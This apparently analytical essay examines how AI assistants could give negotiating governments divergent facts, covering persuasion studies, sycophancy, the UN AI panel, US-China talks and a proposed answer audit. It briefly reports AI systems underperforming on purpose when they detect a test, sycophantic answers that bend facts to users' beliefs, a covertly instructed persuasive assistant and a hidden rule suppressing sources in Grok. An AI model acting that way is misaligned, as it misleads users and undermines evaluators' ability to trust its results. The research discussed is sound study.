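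Approval does not always require a vote in parliament. A debtor country's unions, for example, can block an austerity deal with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate.

Beliefs about facts can shrink a win-set. Suppose the talks about the airstrike turn to compensation. Israel's parliament would approve up to $120,000 for each person it believes the strike killed, and Egypt's would refuse less than $90,000 for each person it believes died. (Both amounts are invented.) If Egyptians believe the toll is 100, their government needs at least $9 million. What the Israeli government can offer depends on the toll Israelis believe:

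| Toll Israelis believe | Most that Israel would approve | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12.0 million | $9.0 to $12.0 million |
| 90 | $10.8 million | $9.0 to $10.8 million |
| 80 | $9.6 million | $9.0 to $9.6 million |
| 73 | $8.8 million | none |

No deal is possible once the Israeli figure falls below 75. If both parliaments believed the figure was 73, any sum from about $6.6 million to $8.8 million would pass, because a shared mistake lowers both the minimum and the maximum acceptable sum. The negotiators could also avoid the problem by agreeing on a payment per death and leaving the count to a commission.

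A slightly smaller win-set can help a government bargain. If Israelis believe 90, a compromise halfway between the two limits costs $9.9 million instead of $10.5 million. American negotiators used similar leverage over the Panama Canal, warning the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A government in this position may be slow to correct a mistake its public has picked up from an assistant. But a leader who misjudges the public mood may sign a deal in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

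Disagreement within a country can make a deal easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, a country can accept deal A, deal B or neither. If 45 per cent of people would accept only A, 45 per cent only B and 10 per cent either, both deals have 55 per cent support. If 90 per cent would accept only A and 10 per cent either, B has only 10 per cent support and fails. Answers fitted to individuals could divide opinion within a country, so they might do less harm than answers in one language that move a whole public's opinion in the same direction.

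However, this works only when people at home want different things from the deal. Few people complain that an arms treaty cuts the other side's weapons too much, so dividing the public over such a treaty mostly adds opponents. Facts may also not change what people want. A legislator who opposes any payment to Egypt would vote no whether the toll was 73 or 100.

### How many people ask assistants about public affairs

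The Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, bases its annual digital news report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news.

General use is much higher. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. About half use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13 per cent use them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so more people may see AI answers that way than by opening a chatbot. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom found that 54 per cent of adults use AI tools, while 85 per cent use mainstream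 media for news.

Elections attract some additional interest. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 American voters, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

People who use chatbots for news may have disproportionate political influence. The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. People on the far left and far right are also more likely than average to use them. Forty-four per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. In the 27 markets where the survey asked, fewer than half of those who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original reports.

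However, most conversations with assistants have nothing to do with politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and under 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On the study's own platform, 0.7 per cent of conversations were about the war in Iran.

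### What conversations do to people's views

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that discussing a conspiracy theory with an AI model reduced people's belief in it by about 20 per cent on average. Later work suggests that such effects come largely from factual claims. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections in 2025 and found them much less persuasive without factual claims. That paper's own experiments suggest that a model can greatly reduce belief in conspiracy theories without being eloquent or warm. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds.

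The factual claims do not have to be true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for positions on ten British policy issues in text chats. The models moved participants' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. They also wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

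People changed their opinions more when a conversation contained more checkable claims, and the total number of these claims predicted the change better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing their partner's inaccurate claims. A long answer full of wrong figures about a neighbour's pollution could therefore be quite convincing.

These effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated their views a second time. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, still found an effect on the moral judgements of about 50 people after two weeks. Governments often negotiate for years, so a conversation at the start of the talks would probably matter little by the time of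 ratification, though one in the week before a vote could matter more.

In these experiments, researchers had told the models to persuade people, and participants had agreed to talk about the subject. Velez and colleagues tested an assistant in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own and paid 3,160 American voters to have at least ten conversations a week with it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

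Eight weeks of this moved users' views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread). Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

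Four in ten users of the persuasive assistant never saw it mention basic income. Users whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject received more arguments but were no more persuaded. Compared with the control group, users of the persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

As a rough estimate from these numbers, if a tenth of the voters in a referendum had a conversation as effective as the open one, all pushing the same way, the result would shift by about two points. That could decide a close vote, but most treaties never face a referendum. Voters can also put pressure on legislators. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition, though again the researchers had told the models to persuade.

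The basic income experiment is a weaker guide to what happens when people simply ask for a fact. Someone asking how many people an airstrike killed may have no figure in mind and could easily adopt the first one they get. Renault and colleagues' experiment with fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity suggests that people take in such answers.

### Whether the effects differ between countries

Labelling an assistant as the product of a rival country may do little to protect people from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot. They told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, although everyone was talking to GPT-4o. Participants started with less trust in the supposedly Chinese chatbot's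 character and intentions, but it changed their views just as much.

A corrected belief may not last long in any country. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a fact-checking chatbot on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. The chatbot made people slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, but this advantage had disappeared a week later. The chatbot group's performance declined most sharply in India and Singapore, although the researchers conclude that the rate at which the benefit faded did not vary by country.

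### Officials who draft with assistants

An assistant's answer can reach a negotiator through an official's brief, without first affecting public opinion. The Belfer Center reported that diplomats already use AI for their briefings. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes similar use in other parts of government. In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 British officials used an in-house assistant called Redbox, sending it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become available. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT.

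It is harder to find out what officials ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of algorithms, requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In one, he asked ChatGPT to define "digital inclusion".

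AlgorithmWatch also tested models with the kind of prompt an official might write. The prompts asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, and the researchers varied details such as who would read it. In one example, replacing a centre-left German politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Similar changes did not always have this effect, and the group did not try to measure how often they did.

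Some guidance for officials recommends telling the assistant who a brief is for. If officials in two foreign ministries followed this advice, each would name a minister whose views about the other country might be well known. The assistants could then assess the same evidence differently, even if neither official had expressed an opinion.

### The American tariffs of April 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration announced separate tariff rates for many countries. Observers soon worked out a formula that reproduced the rates. It divided the American trade deficit in goods with a country by American goods imports from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum rate of 10 per cent. If the United States imported $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit would be 60 per cent of imports and the tariff 30 per cent. The administration published a longer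 formula, but two of its terms cancelled out.

People then asked several chatbots how to fix trade deficits and got much the same formula, along with warnings that it was too simple. Some inferred that officials had taken the formula from a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch considers this likely but calls the example "admittedly unprovable". Dividing a deficit by imports is a fairly obvious way to turn it into a percentage, so officials could have thought of it themselves. A chatbot with web access might also have found the formula in news coverage of the tariffs. The officials' drafts or prompts could show where the formula came from.

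Even if the story is true, it supports a different worry, because several companies' chatbots gave the same answer. Officials would have picked up a mistake the chatbots shared, rather than a claim that only their own side believed. The United States also imposed these tariffs alone, so it didn't need other governments to accept the calculation.

### Delegations with and without their own experts

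Large delegations are well protected against a wrong answer. They can consult intelligence agencies, government scientists and lawyers, and several people are likely to check an important figure before anyone commits to it. A superpower can estimate the range of a rival's missile without a chatbot. Even if the public is confused about that range, a government with a secure majority may be able to ratify the treaty.

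Small states have fewer people to check an assistant's answers. Some have only a handful of diplomats at the United Nations to follow many committees at once, and an assistant's summary may be the only briefing they have time to read. This argument from staffing is plausible, but it does not show that assistants have misled such delegations. Without an assistant, these diplomats might have to rely on a brief from a larger ally with its own interests, or have no brief at all.

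Small states can also share experts, as island states do in climate talks and many delegations did at the law of the sea conference. One small delegation's mistake is unlikely to stop a treaty among many countries, though it could easily stop an agreement with a neighbour over a shared fishery.

### Carrying out a treaty and judging compliance

After ratification, a treaty depends on people who may not have attended the talks, such as customs officers looking for banned chemicals and statisticians reporting emissions. Putnam's definition of ratification covers them too, because it includes decisions needed to put an agreement into effect.

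A statistician might ask an assistant how much carbon dioxide a cement plant releases per tonne of cement. If the country makes 10 million tonnes of cement a year, an answer of 0.4 tonnes instead of 0.5 would lower its reported emissions by a million tonnes. But climate reporting has published methods, and foreign experts review many of the reports, so there is a good chance that somebody would catch the error.

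Mistakes are harder to catch when analysts judge whether another country is cheating, because they may work in secret with ambiguous evidence. If an analyst tells an assistant that a rival is probably breaking a treaty and then asks for a summary of the evidence, the summary might favour that view, while an analyst on the other side might get one that makes the accusation look baseless. This is conjecture, based on audits of other subjects and AlgorithmWatch's small tests. The effect would matter most where no inspectors could give both governments the same report, as in the dispute over the 1987 missile treaty.

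## Agreements on AI itself

Governments are now negotiating over AI too. An official preparing for such talks might ask ChatGPT how likely AI is to cause a disaster, or ask DeepSeek how far Chinese chips lag behind American ones. Both assistants come from companies that an agreement might regulate. Even experts who never consult an assistant find these facts harder to establish than a death toll or a tonnage of CFCs.

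### Which facts, and why they are hard to share

Suppose two governments want to ban AI systems above a certain level of danger until scientists know how to control them. They would need to know:

1. what today's systems can do
2. how fast the systems are improving
3. how likely they are to cause serious harm
4. who has the computing power to build them
5. whether each side is keeping to the ban.

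The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the United Nations, has gathered evidence that bears on all five. Researchers mostly use tests to measure what AI systems can do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. But a model may have memorised the answers from its training text. It may also detect that it is being tested and could then do badly on purpose, a problem that chemists do not face when they measure CFCs.

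The panel cites an estimate that the length of software task leading AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, has been doubling every four to seven months. The Montreal Protocol allows up to four years between scientific reviews. In that time, the task length would grow about 116-fold if it doubled every seven months, and more than 4,000-fold if it doubled every four. Nobody knows whether either pace will last that long, but the difference would matter much sooner. If the ban applied to systems that could handle tasks 16 times longer than today's can, the governments would have 28 months at the slower pace and 16 at the faster one, so they could disagree about whether a two-year negotiation would finish in time.

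Any government with a suitable instrument can measure the ozone above its own territory, but only the developer can test an AI model it has not shared. In the spring of 2026, unreleased models found security flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The developers then limited access to selected organisations. According to the panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

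Computing power is easier to count, because advanced AI needs large data centres and a few companies dominate the supply of chips. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. These figures leave out secret clusters and count computers by location, which may differ from who uses them. In November 2026 the American government tightened its limits on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese companies rented half of the power located outside the two countries, China's share would be 15 per cent by location and 20 per cent by use. The ozone negotiators had a similar choice between counting the CFCs a country made and those it consumed, and settled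 it in the treaty text.

The likelihood of serious harm is the hardest of the five to settle. Dimitrov concluded from the ozone and forest talks that governments most need reliable knowledge of harm that crosses borders. Harm from AI could cross borders, since anyone in the world can download a model once its developer has published the weights. But the size of that harm is far less certain than the link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer. The panel warns of possible "catastrophic outcomes", yet says it cannot draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including the misuse of AI to make biological and chemical weapons. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late.

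There is also no established way to check compliance. The panel says that even verifying that a system works as its makers intended is an open problem. Treaty inspectors would also have to establish that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to give governments independent scientific advice on AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity and include two people from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. It first met on 3 March 2026 and first gathered in person in Madrid in April. Its task is to record what scientists agree and disagree about, without recommending policies.

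The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's web page for the *Preliminary Report* calls it "a common scientific starting point" for that meeting. At the launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

A public launch lets each government know that the others have the report too, which a private answer from an assistant cannot do. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes both co-chairs' warnings and does not dispute them. But common factual ground also requires the parties to accept the facts, and the panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any government's views. Language is a smaller obstacle, as the UN's page offers the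 summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French. An assistant that searches in Chinese or Russian may therefore find less of the detail.

One chapter of the report has the title "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". It describes three dangers:

1. People gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood.
2. Liars benefit because they can dismiss real evidence as fake.
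3. AI-generated posts make it look as though the public agrees on something when it does not.

The panel is mainly concerned here with democratic debate, but the second danger could also affect a treaty. A government accused of secretly training a forbidden model could claim that a leaked document or a photograph of its data centre was fake. Elsewhere, the panel cites evidence that language models reflect the ideology of their creators.

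In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Tony Oweke argues that such a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that the two conflict. Scientists need the freedom to report findings that governments dislike, while governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. During the talks that created the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and more say in choosing its members. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

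Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be free of influence from large technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main job at an American one. The founding resolution also left the panel's working rules vague. In the climate panel, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides such rules, and governments review drafts and approve summaries.

If Meyer is right that states acting jointly need some control over the scientists who advise them, the AI panel may have too little government involvement to settle a dispute between rivals. But if governments had to approve its reports, they might arrive too late to be of much use. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, and even at the slower pace of improvement, the length of tasks AI can complete would double twelve times in seven years. The AI panel reports every year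 and can publish shorter briefs in between, under lighter scientific review.

### The dispute over what AI is

The panel's definition of AI has also drawn criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces how official definitions have changed. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision referred only to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept that phrase but added that people design a system to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

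Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look as if it arrived by itself, and that laws based on the wording could let developers avoid responsibility. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but less so of the rest of the report. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The panel also notes that private companies make many of these decisions.

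The more practical problem for a treaty is that all of these definitions are very broad. They would cover a spam filter as well as a system that could help someone attack a power grid. Negotiators would have to write a narrower definition into the treaty, where any official could check it, perhaps based on the amount of computing power used in training.

### Other sources of common facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an alternative scientific reference. It grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and the UK government describes its interim edition as the first time the international community jointly built a shared scientific understanding of the subject. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The report concentrates on general-purpose systems and their risks, in more technical detail than the UN panel, whose subjects range from farming to children's rights.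 Fewer governments took part in creating the report, so countries that were left out may find it less acceptable as a reference.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both reports use the idea of an evidence dilemma. This overlap helps governments that want a consistent account, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be. A government that distrusted Bengio's view of the risks could object to both reports.

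Neither group of scientists can routinely test a model that a company has not released, but some outsiders now can. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

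OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These evaluators could supply the facts that other governments most lack, and METR's presence at both companies might make the results easier to compare. But a delay of a few months is long when abilities double every four to seven months. The Chinese government also had no part in choosing the evaluators and cannot see what the companies redact, so it might reasonably wonder whether a missing paragraph concerns a trade secret or a dangerous ability.

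### Asking an assistant about its own industry

An official who cannot wait for the next report may ask an AI assistant, but when the subject is AI, the company behind the assistant has a stake in the answer. Developers can interfere with such answers. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns the company that makes Grok, of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer at the company said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. A similar instruction could affect answers about AI regulation.

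It is harder to predict which way a company's interests would tilt its assistant's answers. A company facing a strict treaty might want its assistant to play down the danger. But Salvaggio argues that warnings of human extinction work as free advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. A leading company could also welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

A government that believed it was far behind in AI might welcome a pause, while one that expected to take the lead within a year would probably refuse. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If Chinese officials kept getting AI answers saying that China had nearly caught up, and American officials kept getting answers saying that it never would, the two sides would value the same pause very differently.

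Some answers would differ even without bias. An assistant that does not search the web depends on its training text, which may be many months old. Suppose one assistant's training text ends six months before another's, and each reports the longest software task that AI could complete when its text ended. The second figure will be 1.8 times the first if the length doubles every seven months, or 2.8 times if it doubles every four. A web search should close much of this gap for public models, but it cannot find results that companies have not published.

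Evidence about other subjects only partly shows what assistants tell people about AI. Timoneda measured whether answers followed the user, not whether they favoured the company that made the assistant. Samokhodskyi recorded Alice replacing a truthful answer about Bucha with a refusal, which shows how a rule can suppress a fact, but the Russian government has an unusually strong interest in that war. Western assistants did well on the same questions.

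A test for answers that favour the developer would have to separate loyalty from honest judgement. Suppose companies A and B each make an assistant, and researchers score how favourably each assistant describes each company's safety record, from 0 to 10. Write s(A, B) for the score that A's assistant gives B. The combined self-favouring is then

[s(A, A) − s(A, B)] + [s(B, B) − s(B, A)].

If A really is two points safer and both assistants are fair, the first bracket is 2, the second is −2, and the total is zero. Suppose instead that A's assistant gives A a 7 and B a 5, while B's assistant gives both companies a 6. The total is then 2, so at least one assistant seems to favour its maker, but researchers couldn't tell which from the total. They could ask an assistant from a third company. If it also puts A two points ahead, B's assistant is probably the biased one. They would have to repeat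 the questions to average out random variation, and ask them in English and Chinese to see whether the language affects the scores. For a treaty, they should also ask about plain facts, such as each country's share of computing power.

### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had no treaty limiting the technology. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of safety talks. Former American officials told him the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which would make the talks a source of facts.

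In September Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the system later that month. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

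The two governments use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council announcement, which called it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese announcement did not use the new term.

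Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An assistant relying on the American text could therefore tell an official that the dialogue was about a future technology, while one relying on the Chinese text could say that it covered today's chatbots. There is no sign so far that the difference has caused a dispute, and either side could clear it up by asking.

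Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone's choice of target might fall under the first version but not the second. The story quotes no Chinese official on which version Xi accepted.

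Other accounts of the meeting are also hard to reconcile. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on basic safety measures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation on the same day. Both could be true, since a government can reject global rules and still accept a few with one rival.

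None of this coverage attributes a dispute between the two governments to an AI assistant's answers. The main disagreements are about interests. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) names AI chips and export controls, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) add an unfinished tariff deal and American domestic politics. Both governments agree that the United States restricts chip sales but disagree about whether it should.

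Some of the quarrels are partly about facts. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft, and Bessent has said that people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies and company engineers can check such claims better than a chatbot can, but they may be unwilling to show the other side their evidence.

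The alert system will depend on shared facts more directly. Public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an AI system breaks into a bank's network during a test and engineers stop it within an hour. One government might count this as a serious incident, while the other might count only incidents that cause damage. If the first government later learned of the break-in from the press, it could think the other had concealed it. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a list of incidents to report. Trump and Xi could next discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

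## Ways to keep a shared set of facts

The fourth premise of the argument is that nothing else restores the shared facts once assistants have given the two sides different ones, but several things might. AI companies could make their assistants give every user the same figure, and outsiders could test whether they do. Governments could also agree to treat one source as authoritative between them, regardless of what assistants answer, as treaty bodies did long before assistants existed.

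### What developers tell their models to do

A developer could let tone, length and examples change with the user while the facts stay the same. OpenAI adopted a similar approach in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the "factual aspects" of an answer to an objective question should not differ with the user's phrasing. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion or empathise, but it should not change its position just to agree.

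In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This partly fills the gap Timoneda noticed in the earlier rules, but the answer should depend only on what a user wants, not on what they believe about an airstrike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

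In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to assert only what it believes to be true, to express no more or less confidence than it has, and not to mislead by selective emphasis. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to placate people.

OpenAI's rule applies across answers to different users, while Anthropic's applies to each answer separately. If a Hebrew search turns up one credible report of 73 deaths and an Arabic search turns up one of 100, an assistant could honestly give each of the two officials a figure marked as uncertain, and the figures would still differ by 27. OpenAI's rule comes closer to what a treaty needs, although it is unclear whether "phrased" covers the language a question is asked in.

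The companies also differ on what other businesses may do with their models. Anthropic does not let businesses that build on Claude use it to give people false information that could deceive them. OpenAI's 2025 text let developers explicitly override the default against lying, though the company's separate usage policies restrict deception. This difference could matter if a contractor built a foreign ministry's assistant.

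Some variation between users' answers is harmless. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name several sports teams share. If the model has a record that this user follows the San Francisco team, it can reasonably give that team's roster. Similarly, two officials who ask about "the strike" might get correct figures for two different strikes. The assistant could prevent confusion by naming the place and date of the strike.

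Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, notes that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the whole Spec, GPT-4o scored 72 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87. These scores cover factual consistency and tone, among other things, so they don't show how often a model changes its account of the facts to match a user's opinion. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

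Users can make sycophantic answers less likely by asking questions instead of stating what they believe. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote yes-or-no questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. Models were more sycophantic towards the statements, especially confident ones. Rewording a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An official should therefore ask how many people the strike killed, and avoid opening with "I'm sure it was fewer than 80". An assistant could also reword users' statements as questions automatically.

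### Sorting an assistant's memory

Companies often give a model everything they have stored about a user as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sorting the list would stop irrelevant memories from affecting answers. A second model grouped the memories under eleven headings, such as health, finance and employment, before the assistant saw them. In a more flexible version, the second model could add its own headings, such as "family". The researchers deleted no memories and did not retrain the assistant.

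They tried this on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, with 500 test cases that each paired a question with a set of memories. Of these, 200 tested whether a memory from one part of the user's life would affect an answer about another, which the researchers call leakage. Another 200 tested whether a stored belief made the model agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The last 100 tested whether the model still used a memory when it was relevant.

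They also tried giving the model only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The average results were roughly as follows:

| How the model received memories | Leakage | Failed to use a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56% | 23% |
| Fixed headings | 50% | 24% |
| Flexible headings | 47% | 21% |
| Similar memories only | 24% | 71% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek V3.2, leakage fell from 69 to 55 per cent. Splitting each heading into smaller ones reduced leakage by only 4.2 points on average. Filtering by similarity reduced it most, but the assistant then ignored most of what it should have remembered, and a company selling personalisation would be unlikely to accept that.

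The sorting barely reduced sycophancy, which is the bigger problem for a treaty. Models' answers followed the stored belief in 96.5 per cent of the sycophancy cases with one list and in about 95 per cent with headings. The test cases target known weaknesses, so ordinary users should see much lower rates. The lack of improvement makes sense because a belief and the question it distorts can fall under the same heading. If an official has complained that death tolls are inflated, the complaint and a later question about an airstrike both belong under "employment", so the heading doesn't mark the complaint as irrelevant.

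Sorting needs only an extra model to label the notes. It may work less well with large memories, because no test case had more than about 16 notes, while the people in Dash and colleagues' study supplied about 26 each on average. Sun and colleagues' January 2026 correction targets factual errors more directly, so a company might combine the two.

### Showing when an answer is personalised

If a company can't keep memory out of factual answers, it could at least tell users when memory has affected one. A line under the death toll might read "This answer used your note from March about inflated casualty figures". A button beside it could produce the answer without memory, and a link could let the official share that version with its date, language and sources.

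The link would help negotiators more than the label would. If the Israeli official put the linked page on a screen in the meeting room, the figure would become a public signal. Emailing the link would work less well, because the sender couldn't be sure the other side had opened it. The shared page should also show the answers to the question in both Hebrew and Arabic, since removing the memory would not remove any difference between them.

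Building a reliable label is harder. A model's own account of what influenced it is weak evidence, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledged in their study of sycophancy. A company could instead generate the answer twice, once with memory and once without, and alert the user only if a number, date or name differed. This would roughly double the computing needed for those answers, and random variation would cause some false alarms.

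OpenAI seems to prefer less visible personalisation. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the new Spec, models should work in what they know about a user "silently or naturally" when possible. That makes sense for restaurant suggestions, where constant labels would be tiresome, but with a casualty figure, the official would have no sign that another version exists. Many users would probably ignore a label anyway, just as many in the Reuters Institute's survey seldom clicked through to the original reports.

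### An audit for a treaty

Outsiders can check the companies' work. Findlay (2026), in *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, calls for audits of what each model "knows", before machines become the uncontested judges of truth. An audit for a treaty could be quite small. Suppose Spain and Morocco had an agreement on a shared fish stock, with a joint scientific report. The audit might work like this:

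1. A laboratory that both governments accept takes twenty factual questions from the report, such as the size of the stock and the catch in the baseline year. It decides beforehand how close an answer must be, say within 5 per cent. If the report gives a range, a correct answer has to give the range too.
2. Native speakers translate the questions into Spanish and Arabic, and other translators turn them back into the original language to catch changes in meaning.
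3. Testers put the questions to the three assistants that people in the two countries use most. They use the ordinary apps with web search on, because versions for developers can behave differently, as Renault and colleagues found with Grok.
4. They repeat this for four user profiles: a person with no history, a Spanish official, a Moroccan official, and someone who has often complained that scientists exaggerate the decline in fish. Every profile asks in both languages, which separates the effect of language from that of identity.
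5. They ask each question five times per combination, which gives 20 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 answers.
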